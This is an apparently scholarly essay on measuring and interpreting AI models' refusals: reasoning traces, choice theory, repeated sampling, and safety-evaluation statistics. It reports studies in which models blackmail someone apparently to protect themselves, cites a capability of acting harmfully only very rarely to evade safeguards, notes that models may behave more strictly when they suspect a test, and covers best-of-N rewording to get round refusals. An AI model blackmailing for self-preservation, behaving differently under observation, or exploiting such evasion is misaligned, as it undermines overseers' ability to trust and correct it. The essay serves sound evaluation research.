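A tester therefore can't sort responses into "believed it was a test" and "believed it was real" by searching the traces for the word "test", because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. *Why did my model do that?* distinguishes a model that infers what a test is measuring from one that only notices that its surroundings seem artificial. Many FORTRESS requests imitate attempts to trick a model, so Qwen3-32B could easily find them contrived without guessing their purpose.

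### Whether stated reasons cause the decision

If traces gave a model's real reasons, we could read them to see whether its values or its beliefs had changed. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether traces give those reasons, using a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations from every sentence.

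A model may repeat a point later in its reasoning after the sentence that made it is removed, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the trace. They then compared the outcomes with and without it. Statements about self-preservation, such as one that the model's survival takes precedence over ethics, were the easiest to remove. Removing them usually took one to four attempts and hardly changed the model's choices. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

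For the lock question, a reasoning trace might similarly include a statement that security matters more than convenience, and the model might refuse just as often without it. If so, the statement would be poor evidence that the model's values differed in that sample. But the blackmail result doesn't show that the models had no motive to protect themselves, since a motive could affect the plan without appearing in the text.

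Macar and colleagues also compared two ways of adding a sentence. Sentences that they wrote themselves or copied from other traces had effects close to zero on average. These sentences often seemed out of place, and the model ignored or soon overrode them. The effects were larger when the researchers sampled the model's own continuations and kept one with the intended meaning, and some of these sentences eliminated blackmail altogether. Zhuang and Aranguri placed ready-made sentences at random points, so their experiment could have the same problem as the first method. Their results may understate how much a suspicion matters when the model arrives at it by itself.

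Part of a prompt can also influence a model's reasoning throughout a trace without being mentioned in it. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved increasingly long portions of each trace to a prompt that contained no hint. The more of the trace they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

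The hint's effect came from many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, rather than from any single sentence. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. A suspicion about the person asking the lock question could likewise make refusal more likely with each sentence, even if the trace never mentions a burglar.

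## When a mixed pattern of refusals counts as a preference

Suppose a tester has run all these checks on the lock question. The refusal probability stays at 0.7 over thousands of samples, and neither the judge nor a misreading of the request explains the variation. It is tempting to conclude that the model has a preference, even if a mixed one. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The model's choice probabilities are stable.
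2. Stable probabilities reflect a standing disposition.
3. A disposition that guides choice is a preference.

Under identical conditions, a model's refusal probability stays stable unless the provider changes something, because the network computes the same scores from the same text, apart from rounding. Stability would mean more if it survived changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the options, but Buchanan and Foster's portfolio choices often failed that test. Deliberate pressure can also change how a model ranks values. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues tried six kinds of prompt meant to change these rankings and concluded that the rankings are not stable.

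We can safely infer a standing disposition from a stable refusal rate, but the rate alone doesn't show what the disposition is, or whether it is a preference. A loaded die is disposed to land on six without preferring to. A model with a steady refusal rate of 0.7 may tend to refuse requests that could help a burglar, or it may tend to write "I can't" after certain words, since either tendency could produce that rate.

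The third premise is false as it stands. Someone who puts the left shoe on first on 70% of mornings has a disposition that guides a choice, but not a preference, if they would start with the right shoe whenever it was nearer. Someone who prefers an option will normally give something up to get it. A refusal rate is therefore evidence of a preference only if it changes with the value of the options. For example, it should fall when refusing is worse for the user and rise when helping does more harm.

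Even a refusal rate that responds in this way isn't enough to identify the preference behind it. The preference is hardest to identify when the rate is near one half.

### Four ways to reach an even split

Suppose a model refuses a milder version of the lock question half the time. It may be indifferent, ranking refusing and helping exactly equal. It may be able to resolve the conflict between security and helpfulness, but so narrowly that a small error or change in weight decides each case. The two options may be incomparable for it, so that neither is better and they aren't equal. Or it may randomise deliberately, because it prefers leaving the outcome to chance over settling on either option.

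Philosophers use a small-improvement test to tell indifference from incomparability. The tester makes one option slightly better and checks whether the person now prefers it. Someone indifferent between two jobs should take whichever one pays an extra $50 a year. Someone who can't compare a career in law with a career in music will usually still be torn if the law job pays $50 more, even though they would take that job over the same law job without the extra $50.

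For the lock question, the tester could add a locksmith's phone number to the refusal and offer the model this improved refusal or full help. A second test, which bears on deliberate randomising, offers a coin toss between the two options at a small cost, such as a delay for the user:

| Cause of the even split | Choice of the improved refusal over helping | Response to the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, no errors | Rises to 100% | Turns it down, since it gains nothing |
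| Close conflict | Rises gradually as the improvement grows | Turns it down |
| Incomparability | Stays near 50% | Could go either way |
| Deliberate randomising | Stays mixed until one option is clearly better | Accepts it if the cost is low enough |

In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) set a condition on choice probabilities. A chooser is indifferent between two options only if both compare in the same way with every other option. Suppose a model splits evenly between refusing and plain help, and evenly between refusing and help with a warning, but always picks help with a warning over plain help. It can't be indifferent in both of the even cases, because it would then also be indifferent between the two kinds of help. Ok and Tserenjigmid call such a chooser indecisive.

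Their condition depends only on whether an option is ever chosen, which is a problem for language models. The softmax gives every token some probability, so a model could in principle choose any option occasionally, and such choices always pass the test for indifference. Ok and Tserenjigmid give the example of a chooser who picks one option 99% of the time. This chooser passes too, but a strict preference with rare mistakes is a more plausible explanation. A tester would have to treat, say, anything above 95% as "always".

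Noise also weakens the small-improvement test. If a model is indifferent but its choices have graded error, an improvement worth a tenth of the error's standard deviation raises the refusal rate from 50% to only 54%. A tester would need about 2,450 samples of each menu for an 80% chance of detecting that increase, and with fewer samples might mistake indifference for incomparability.

How often the model picks the improved refusal over the plain one shows how large the improvement is compared with the noise. Suppose it does so 95% of the time. If the model is indifferent between the plain refusal and helping, and the noise is the same in every comparison, it should also pick the improved refusal over helping 95% of the time. A rate of 55% would rule out indifference with equal noise, and about 20 samples of each menu would be enough to see the difference.

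It would not establish incomparability, though. In He and Natenzon's model, errors are rarer when the options are similar. Two refusals that differ only in a phone number are easy to compare, but refusing and helping are much harder to compare. If the second comparison were 13 times harder, a model with a complete ranking would produce both the 95% and the 55%. Larger improvements may help separate these explanations. A model with a complete ranking should choose the improved option steadily more often as the improvement grows, while a model that finds the options incomparable should change its choices little until the improved option is better in every respect that matters.

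People often don't switch from one option to another at a single point as the value of one changes. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva held one option fixed, varied the other down a list, and let people randomise between them on every line. Most did so on most lines, over ranges of value that the economists call "very large". Exact indifference can't explain this, because a person could be exactly indifferent on at most one line.

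Moral choices show a similar contrast between easy and hard cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, and 86–88% of the time when opinion was divided. A pop-up asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials, so mistaken clicks explain little of the variation. People also varied more on pairs they found difficult, which fits a close conflict or incomparability better than indifference about who gets the kidney.

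### Small improvements and an alligator

*Incoherent Values?* is the closest thing to a small-improvement test on language models. It compared ladders of seven graded outcomes with fixed alternatives. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) Lab took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. The researchers kept 100 ladders on which another model, GPT-5.5, reliably recovered the intended order.

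They then ran the comparisons on sixteen model configurations. As the steps on a ladder get better, a model should pick each one over the same alternative at least as often as the step before. When the alternative was saving one alligator from death, GLM-4.5 Hybrid's preference for the human's happiness fell at two steps up the ladder, including the final step to the greatest happiness.

On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences had no step at which improving the option made it less likely to win. Yet the models could tell which step was better, picking the higher of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time. As with incomparability, a recognised improvement doesn't reliably help the option against a third one. But incomparability predicts no change, so it doesn't explain why some improvements made the option less likely to win, and neither does indifference.

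The researchers used temperature 0, so random sampling doesn't explain the falls. For each comparison, they collected ten answers with the options in one order and ten with the order reversed. The ten answers in each order would be nearly identical, so win rates would mostly be 0%, 50% or 100%. A fall from 100% to 50% could mean that a new wording changed the answer in only one order. The researchers also report that models usually committed firmly to one option. Few comparisons therefore started from the even split that a small-improvement test requires, and none involved refusing a request.

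The scoring overrates some models and underrates others. A sequence passes if it never falls, so a model that chooses the alligator at all seven steps passes without responding to the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but also the smallest share of sequences with a statistically significant trend, 58.0%. Turning reasoning on raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, from 25.3% to 58.2% for the smallest, but reduced the share with a significant trend for each. Part of the gain may therefore come from flatter sequences rather than more coherent values.

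GLM-4.5 Base, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, scored 10.1%. The lab's summary of *Incoherent Values?* treats this as strong support for the view that such models are superpositions of many personas. However, the researchers calculated this model's choices from its token probabilities instead of counting its answers. With this method, a dip of a tenth of a percentage point counts as a failure, though 20 answers would rarely reveal it. A curve that never falls fitted the base model's choices slightly better than most other models' choices, which suggests that many of its failures were tiny.

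Models were least consistent on religion and personal freedom and most consistent on life and species. The researchers attribute this to moral disagreement in the training data, which would fit a conflict between values. But their checks left only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

### Leaving the choice to chance

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) provides the best evidence that people sometimes vary their choices on purpose. In the experiment, 80 students chose between pairs of lotteries. In one part, each pair came up several times, far apart and without warning. In another, each pair came up three times in a row, and the students were told this. Only one randomly selected round counted for payment, so students couldn't spread their risk across several payouts by varying their choices.

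When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one pair, compared with 71% when the repetitions were in a row. Nearly all the changes involved four hard pairs, such as a lottery that usually paid 38 tokens and sometimes 77 against one that paid 16 or 94 with equal chance. On pairs where one lottery was clearly better, at most 6% of students changed their answer.

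Agranov and Ortoleva argue that neither a passing mood nor a mistake should change when the same question is repeated seconds later. Of the students who answered a repeated question differently, 79% wrote afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often to hedge. In some rounds the students could also pay one token, worth five cents, to have a coin decide, and 29% did so at least once, which someone who was merely indifferent would have no reason to do.

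A chooser who values outcomes in several ways can have good reason to hedge. Suppose refusing the lock question scores 10 for security and 0 for helpfulness, while helping scores 0 for security and 10 for helpfulness. A cautious chooser who judges each option by its worse score gives both options 0. A coin toss between them averages 5 on each score, so this chooser prefers the coin toss. Agranov and Ortoleva use a model of this kind, in which the person evaluates every lottery by the least favourable of several utility functions.

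They acknowledge that their data can't rule out random preferences that change even between consecutive questions. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney later ran an experiment to separate the explanations and found that ordinary stochastic choice accounted for most of the mixing, and a taste for mixing or incomplete preferences for only a small share. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the original pattern and linked it to conflicts between striking features of the lotteries rather than to the difficulty of the task. Conflict and deliberate randomising may therefore often occur together.

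A language model can't deliberately vary its answers across separate calls, because it has no record of what it answered in the others. It doesn't choose the decoder's random draws either. If training rewards a policy that refuses 92% of the time and complies the rest of the time, that mixture may be the best solution to the training objective, but this doesn't imply that the model prefers to leave the decision to chance.

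A closer analogue would put the whole decision into one call. The tester could tell the model that three users have sent the same lock question, ask for a decision on each, and explain that only one of the three decisions, picked at random, will take effect. If the model refused some and helped others, its reasoning trace might show whether it meant to hedge, although a model may also vary its answers because three identical ones look odd. A cleaner test would offer the model a coin-tossing tool with a small penalty for using it. A model that used the tool for the lock question but not for plainly safe or dangerous requests would match the students' behaviour. Nobody appears to have run either test on refusals.

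Hedging would also work less well for a model than for a student with a single payment, because a burglar can ask the model again after a refusal.

### One chooser or many

When we speak of "the model's preference", we assume that there is one chooser. Economists use the same equations for one person whose ranking varies and for a population of people who each have a fixed ranking. A refusal probability of 0.7 could likewise describe one model whose choices vary, or a population of samples of which 70% prefer refusing and 30% prefer helping. If it describes a population, the mix is across samples, and no single chooser has a mixed preference.

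What counts as a defect depends on which view we take. If samples split evenly among three rankings, their choices can form a cycle, as in the earlier example. On the population view, such a cycle is a well-known hazard of majority voting and doesn't make any voter irrational. If the model is a single chooser, however, the cycle means that its choice frequencies don't give an overall ranking of the options.

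In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends giving a model a role, such as weather forecaster, and testing whether its answers are consistent within that role. He argues that it isn't clear whether answers given in different roles should agree. A single sample might similarly count as a chooser, since everything in it shares one context. But to treat a sample as a chooser with its own ranking, we need evidence that its decisions are consistent with each other. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* looked for this within single sessions and found that, with standard prompts, models' values did not correlate with each other as people's do.

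A typical refusal is one decision with a sentence or two of explanation. Saying that the sample has its own private preference adds nothing to the fact that it refused. The population view is useful only when one context produces several decisions, as in a long conversation or in branches from the same trace, and those decisions agree with each other more than decisions from different contexts do. Otherwise, it is better to attribute the preference to the model under fixed settings, because only the model has a pattern of choices to explain.

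### Whether a model can have preferences at all

Choice theory requires preferences only in the "as if" sense that Chawla and colleagues adopt. Philosophers disagree about whether having preferences in this sense is enough to actually have them. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the assumption that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this view to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They stress that, on this view, having beliefs and desires depends on the overall pattern of behaviour and requires no particular internal mechanism.

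For an interpretationist, a steady refusal rate of 0.7 on one prompt is very little evidence of a preference. To count as a preference, "the model prefers to refuse when the risk to others outweighs the user's need" must explain its responses to many requests, including new ones, better than "the model writes 'I can't' after certain words". Tests that change the harm, the wording and the options therefore test whether the model has a preference at all, as well as which one it has. Interpretationism also implies that some of the disputes about error have no answer. If fixed values with errors and changing values without errors explain everything the model does equally well, there may be no fact about which it has.

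Interpretationism risks attributing preferences too widely. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that on some pure versions, even a thermometer might have beliefs and desires. Supplemented versions also require a system to meet background conditions. The paper concludes that all the viable interpretationist theories, and related theories based on dispositions, attribute desires to language agents. It also discusses a hedonic theory of desire, on which a system that can't be conscious seemingly can't have desires, however coherent its choices are.

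*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) uses two criteria for having a mind, internal representations of the world and dispositions to act. A mixed pattern of refusals is mainly evidence about the second. If a disposition to refuse disappears when the tester rewords the question, it is a poor candidate for a desire. It is a better candidate if it persists through rewording and varies with how harmful the request is, even if the model refuses only 70% of the time.

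Sceptics deny that such patterns are enough to establish a preference. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models can't plausibly have the intentions that would give their words meaning. If that is right, "I can't help with that" doesn't express a decision to decline, even though the user still gets no instructions. The sceptic can accept the same probabilities, tests for cycles and response curves, but denies that they describe what the model wants.

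### What choices cannot reveal

Suppose we accept that a model has values and sometimes fails to act on them. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents its values, and a planner, which turns values into actions and contains all its biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Three extreme descriptions of a model fit every refusal and every answer it will ever give:

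| Values | Planner |
|---|---|
| It values doing exactly what it does | Always does what is best by its values |
| It values the opposite of what it does | Always does what is worst by its values |
| It values nothing | Follows fixed rules |

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these descriptions, because a few extra lines can turn any program that reproduces the model's behaviour into one of them. A more sensible account, in which the model values safety and helpfulness but is swayed by wording, has to specify both the values and the errors, and is unlikely to be much shorter.

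In practice, an assumption about what counts as a mistake rules out the absurd descriptions, because behaviour alone can't. The error models assume that the chooser picks the better option more than half the time. The test with the tenant and the burglar treats help for the burglar as an error. Stricter tests of consistency still require such an assumption. Andrews points out that choices which satisfy every axiom can be rationalised by some objective, and often by many, but the axioms don't restrict which one.

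A second result, which Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer published in 2021, is that the more frequent choice can have the lower average value if the noise is asymmetric. Suppose a model values refusing 1 unit above helping in 70% of samples and 3 units below it in the other 30%. It refuses 70% of the time, but its average valuation favours helping, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. If the noise were symmetric around the average, the more frequent choice would always have the higher average value, but choice frequencies can't show whether the noise is symmetric.

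Response times can make up for this in people, who tend to decide faster when the difference in value is larger. If a person behaved like this model, the rare decisions to help would be the quick ones. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, describe the 2021 result as a condition under which choices and response times together reveal which option a person prefers. The condition is that, by every point in time, at least as many decisions have gone to refusing as to helping. To see why it works, let v be the momentary value of refusing minus that of helping. Its average is

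average of v = ∫ [P(v > a) − P(v < −a)] da, for a from 0 to infinity

If larger gaps always produce faster decisions, the first probability is the share of decisions that have gone to refusing by a certain time, and the second is the share that have gone to helping. If the first is never smaller than the second, the average can't be negative, whatever the shape of the noise.

Echenique and colleagues use response times to estimate how people trade money now against money later. They fitted their model to 100 choices per person and predicted 40 other choices with an average error rate of 6%, lower than when they used choices alone.

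A language model's response time in seconds is no substitute, because it depends on the server's load and the length of the text. The gap between the scores for a refusing and a helpful first token gives only the same information as the choice probability. A classifier that reads the model's internal state before the trace begins can't distinguish samples that involved a large difference in value from those that involved a small one, because every sample of a prompt starts from the same state.

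The measurement has to vary between samples, as response times do. One candidate is the point in each reasoning trace at which the outcome settles, which a tester can find by branching. Imagine 100 traces about the lock question, 70 of which end in refusal:

| Share of the trace written | Settled on refusing | Settled on helping |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 25 |
| 30% | 40 | 28 |
| 100% | 70 | 30 |

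Refusing is much more common than helping in the end, but helping is more common at the first cut, so these data would not establish that the model values refusing more on average. They would if refusing had been more common at every cut, provided that a larger difference in value makes the outcome settle earlier and does so equally for both options. Neither assumption is safe for a model, because its opening words can settle the outcome for reasons unrelated to value. The tester could check the first assumption by seeing whether pairs where one option is plainly better settle sooner than close ones.

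Researchers might instead look inside the network for a state that works as a desire. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a method in which researchers specify the functions that a desire normally has, find an internal state that performs them, and conclude that the model has the desire. However, the paper argues that the tools are undermined in standard cases by doubts about whether such findings carry over to realistic conditions, and that interpretability therefore needs behavioral evidence. An internal signal that rises with danger might represent the value of refusing, the estimated chance that the user is a burglar, or the likelihood that the model is about to write "I can't". To tell which, a tester would still have to vary the request and the options and see what the model does.

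## What alignment evaluations should measure and report

Suppose two models each comply with 1% of harmful requests on average. The first has a 1% chance of complying with any prompt, while the second always complies with 1% of prompts and always refuses the rest. An evaluator who sends each of 1,000 prompts once can't distinguish the models, because both comply about ten times. But if the evaluator sends each prompt 100 times in separate calls, the first model complies at least once on about 63% of prompts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and the second still complies on only 1%.

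The two models also need different fixes. The developer of the concentrated model can find the prompts on which it tends to fail and train on them. The uniform model is equally likely to fail on any prompt, so its developer has no particular prompts to target, and anyone who keeps asking has a 50% chance of getting an answer within 69 attempts.

An average can hide differences between topics as well as between prompts. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests overall but failed more than 25% of the time on requests about illegal and controlled substances.

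### Estimating the spread across prompts

Most real models probably fall between the two extremes, and a beta-binomial model can describe where. In it, each prompt has its own probability of compliance, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The average probability is α / (α + β). If α + β is large, all prompts have nearly the same probability, as in the uniform model. If α + β is close to zero, almost every prompt has a probability near 0 or 1, as in the concentrated model.

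When a tester samples a random prompt n times, the chance of seeing k compliances is

P(k of n) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and B(a, b) is the beta function, the integral of tᵃ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. A computer finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The chance that a prompt yields at least one compliance in N tries is then

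P(at least one in N) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

The table adds a model with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, which also complies 1% of the time on average:

| Tries per prompt | Uniform model | α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

The fit also improves the estimate for each prompt, which becomes (α + k) / (α + β + n). If the model in the middle column complies once in 20 samples of a prompt, the estimate is 3.7% instead of the raw 5%, because most prompts in the set carry little risk. If it never complies, the estimate is 0.3% instead of zero.

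*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 159 harmful requests, using two models, two judges and three automated ways of rewording requests to get round refusals. From 100 attempts per request, the approach predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The error was 12.0 points for a simpler method that assumes each request's true success rate equals its observed rate. The simpler method fails when successes are rare. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt will probably show none in 100 attempts, so the method counts it as safe, although it would almost certainly succeed within 1,000.

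Each attempt in that study could also use a new wording, so the results do not isolate the variation from sampling one prompt repeatedly. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe a particular set of requests and may change if the requests do. Long extrapolations also depend on the curve's shape near zero, where testers have the least data. A beta distribution implies that every prompt will eventually yield a harmful answer, which is false for the concentrated model.

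### What a clean record allows a tester to say

If a model never complies in n samples of a prompt, its chance of complying, p, may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n

The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean samples give a bound of 3%, and 300 give 1%. The exact formula is better for small samples, but the bounds are weak, at 14% after 20 samples and 63% after three.

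The bound also depends on whether the tester wants the compliance rate for the tested prompts or for new prompts of the same kind. Suppose a model refuses all 90 prompts in a test three times each. The 270 refusals put the average compliance rate on those 90 prompts below 1.1%, though any one of them could have a much higher rate. For new prompts, the bound may be as high as 3.3%, because if each prompt always gets the same response, the tester has only 90 independent observations.

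A clean record is even weaker evidence when a model can deliberately keep its misbehavior rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "intentionally taking actions very rarely" among capabilities related to evading safeguards. A model that did something harmful once in 100,000 responses would pass a 300-sample test 99.7% of the time.

### More prompts or more samples

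Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a test score into variation between questions and variation between answers to the same question. For K prompts with n samples each, the variance of the average is

(variance between prompts) / K + (average variance within prompts) / (K × n)

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while taking more samples per prompt shrinks only the second. A tester who is limited to 1,000 responses and wants only the average should therefore sample 1,000 prompts once each. If the average compliance rate is 1%, this gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Sampling 50 prompts 20 times each keeps the standard error at 0.3 for the uniform model but raises it to 0.5 for the model with α = 0.1 and to 1.4 for the concentrated model.

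Evaluators still need repeated samples to estimate the spread across prompts, because one response per prompt can't separate variation between prompts from variation between responses to the same prompt. Repeated samples also help when a developer compares two models on the same prompts. Differences in difficulty then largely cancel out, and Wang found that most of the remaining noise usually came from sampling answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing models problem by problem and averaging over several answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Repeated sampling may help less with refusals, since models either refuse every time or comply every time on most harmful prompts.

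An evaluation can gain much less precision from rewordings of one request than from new requests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows this with school maths problems generated from templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 with ten problems from each of ten templates. In the second case, the ordinary 95% interval was about as wide as in the first, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

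The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of problems per source and ρ is the correlation between problems from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository, so a tester needs a pilot study to find ρ for refusals. Widening the intervals this way brought coverage close to 95% for average scores. For the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, however, coverage was only 76% to 85% in the two most concentrated designs. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 16 tries has the same form, so its intervals need separate checks.

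### Two studies of repeated sampling

Two overlapping studies by Broadwater (2026) apply repeated sampling to safety tests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* used the same models and sampling plan with about 225 prompts.

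In the 225-prompt study, Broadwater took three samples per prompt from each model at temperature 0, and the models failed in 14.4% of responses. In 81.7% of the model-prompt pairs, there were no failures. That figure would have been 63% if every pair had carried the same 14.4% risk, and 85.6% if each pair had either always failed or never failed. The observed figure is much closer to the second, so the failures were mostly concentrated in particular pairs, as we would expect at temperature 0.

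Estimates of the failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt in both studies. Samples of that size are reasonable for measuring common failures, though the estimate for a single prompt remains rough. For a refusal probability of 0.7, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points with 20 samples and 13 with 50. These sample sizes are poorly suited to rare failures. If a model has a 1% chance of complying with a prompt, 50 samples will include no compliance about 60% of the time. Larsen recommends smaller samples, but for the easier task of finding each prompt's most common label.

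The comparison between models depended heavily on what counted as a failure. These are the rates at temperature 0 in the 90-prompt study:

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater contrasts the last row with a conventional test, in which three samples per prompt gave the two models nearly equal safety scores of 0.978 and 0.989. He concludes that shallow testing hid the difference. However, extra samples raise the number of prompts with at least one failure, but they don't systematically raise a model's average failure rate. Applying the conventional scoring rule to the labels from the 100-sample test gives scores of about 0.88 and 0.92, and chance is unlikely to explain why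 these are so far below the conventional test's scores. Some other difference between the tests, perhaps in scoring or labelling, probably accounts for much of the contrast.

The judge matters even more when a tester counts prompts with at least one harmful answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses each at temperature 0.8, a search for refusal phrases counted 100% of the requests as succeeding at least once, a trained classifier counted 80%, and a language model with detailed instructions counted 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%.

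Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained no refusal phrase. Like real failures, such errors are more likely to appear as more samples are drawn. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of refusals as compliance, a prompt that the model always refuses has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 samples.

### What a developer should do with a mixed result

Suppose the developer's policy is to refuse the lock question, and the model helps in 6 of 20 samples. If those 6 responses are errors, the developer should make execution more reliable, for instance by having a second model check each draft. A check that catches nine in ten of these errors would reduce the error rate from 30% to 3%. But the checker's mistakes have to be largely independent of the first model's. A checker that reads the first model's reasoning trace and relies on the same false assumption will approve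 the draft.

If the model has a mixed disposition, the developer needs to find out what determines whether it enters the lenient state. The lenient answers may follow traces in which the model assumes the user is a tenant. If so, the developer could train it to ask who owns the lock. The overall rate of helping is a poor measure of whether such training worked. A fall from 30% to 10% could mean that the lenient state has become rarer, or that it is as common as before but the model now helps in only a third of those cases. In the second case, rewording the request in a way that triggers the lenient state more often would still raise the rate. Branching from partial traces can distinguish the two cases.

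Indifference or an unresolved conflict in the model suggests a problem with the policy. To check, the developer could ask five reviewers to separately apply the written policy to the lock question. If they split three to two, the policy is unclear, and further training on their labels would mostly teach the model their disagreement. In that case, the developer should decide when the model should answer questions about locks before counting either an answer or a refusal as a failure. If the reviewers all agree, the policy is clear enough, and the model needs more training on how to apply it.

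### Lowering the temperature

A developer can make refusals more consistent by lowering the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model has a 10% chance of complying with each of 90 harmful prompts and a 60% chance with each of ten others, for an average compliance rate of 15%. If temperature 0 always produces the more likely outcome, the model will refuse the 90 prompts and comply with the ten every time, and its average compliance rate will fall to 10%.

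Setting the temperature to 0 makes it harder to get harmful answers by resending prompts. At temperature 1, someone who sends each of the 100 prompts up to 20 times gets a harmful answer to about 89 of them. At temperature 0, they get answers to only ten, but those arrive on the first attempt. The model also still has a tendency to comply with the other 90, which a user could bring out by rewording the prompt or, if the model is open, by raising the temperature. And temperature 0 doesn't always produce the more likely outcome, whether refusal or compliance, because the probability of that outcome may be spread over many different openings.

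Lower temperatures do not always reduce failures either. In Broadwater's 90-prompt study, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8, while the other three models' rates changed little. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures at temperature 0 were incoherent text, so at least three points of that five-point drop must have come from less incoherence rather than more refusals. In the 225-prompt study, however, Broadwater reports that failures increased with temperature.

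Wang notes that averaging many samples leaves the expected score unchanged, while lowering the temperature can change it. A test at temperature 0 therefore measures a different system from the one users run at temperature 1. Nguyen and colleagues recommend temperature-0 tests only as a control when the deployed model samples at random.

### Why a test rate may not carry over

A model with a mixed disposition can have the same refusal probability in each state during testing and deployment, and still refuse at a different rate overall. Suppose it refuses a request 95% of the time in a strict state and 45% of the time in a lenient one:

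| | Share of strict states | Share of lenient states | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Deployment | 40% | 60% | 65% |

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in a strict state and 45% in a lax one. If it is in the strict state 90% of the time during testing but only 40% of the time in use, harmful answers rise from 10% to 35%, although neither state has changed. Evaluation awareness could cause this shift if suspicion of a test triggers the strict state. Larger test samples would only give a more precise estimate of the 90% refusal rate seen in testing. If testers can measure both states separately, they should report the refusal rate as a range from 45% to 95%, narrowed by any evidence of how often each state occurs in use.

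Instructions from the developer can also shift the rate. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its website, claude.ai, improved Claude Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, and reported the same for Claude Opus 5. Customers who use the API may give the model other instructions or none, so one rate can't describe both settings.

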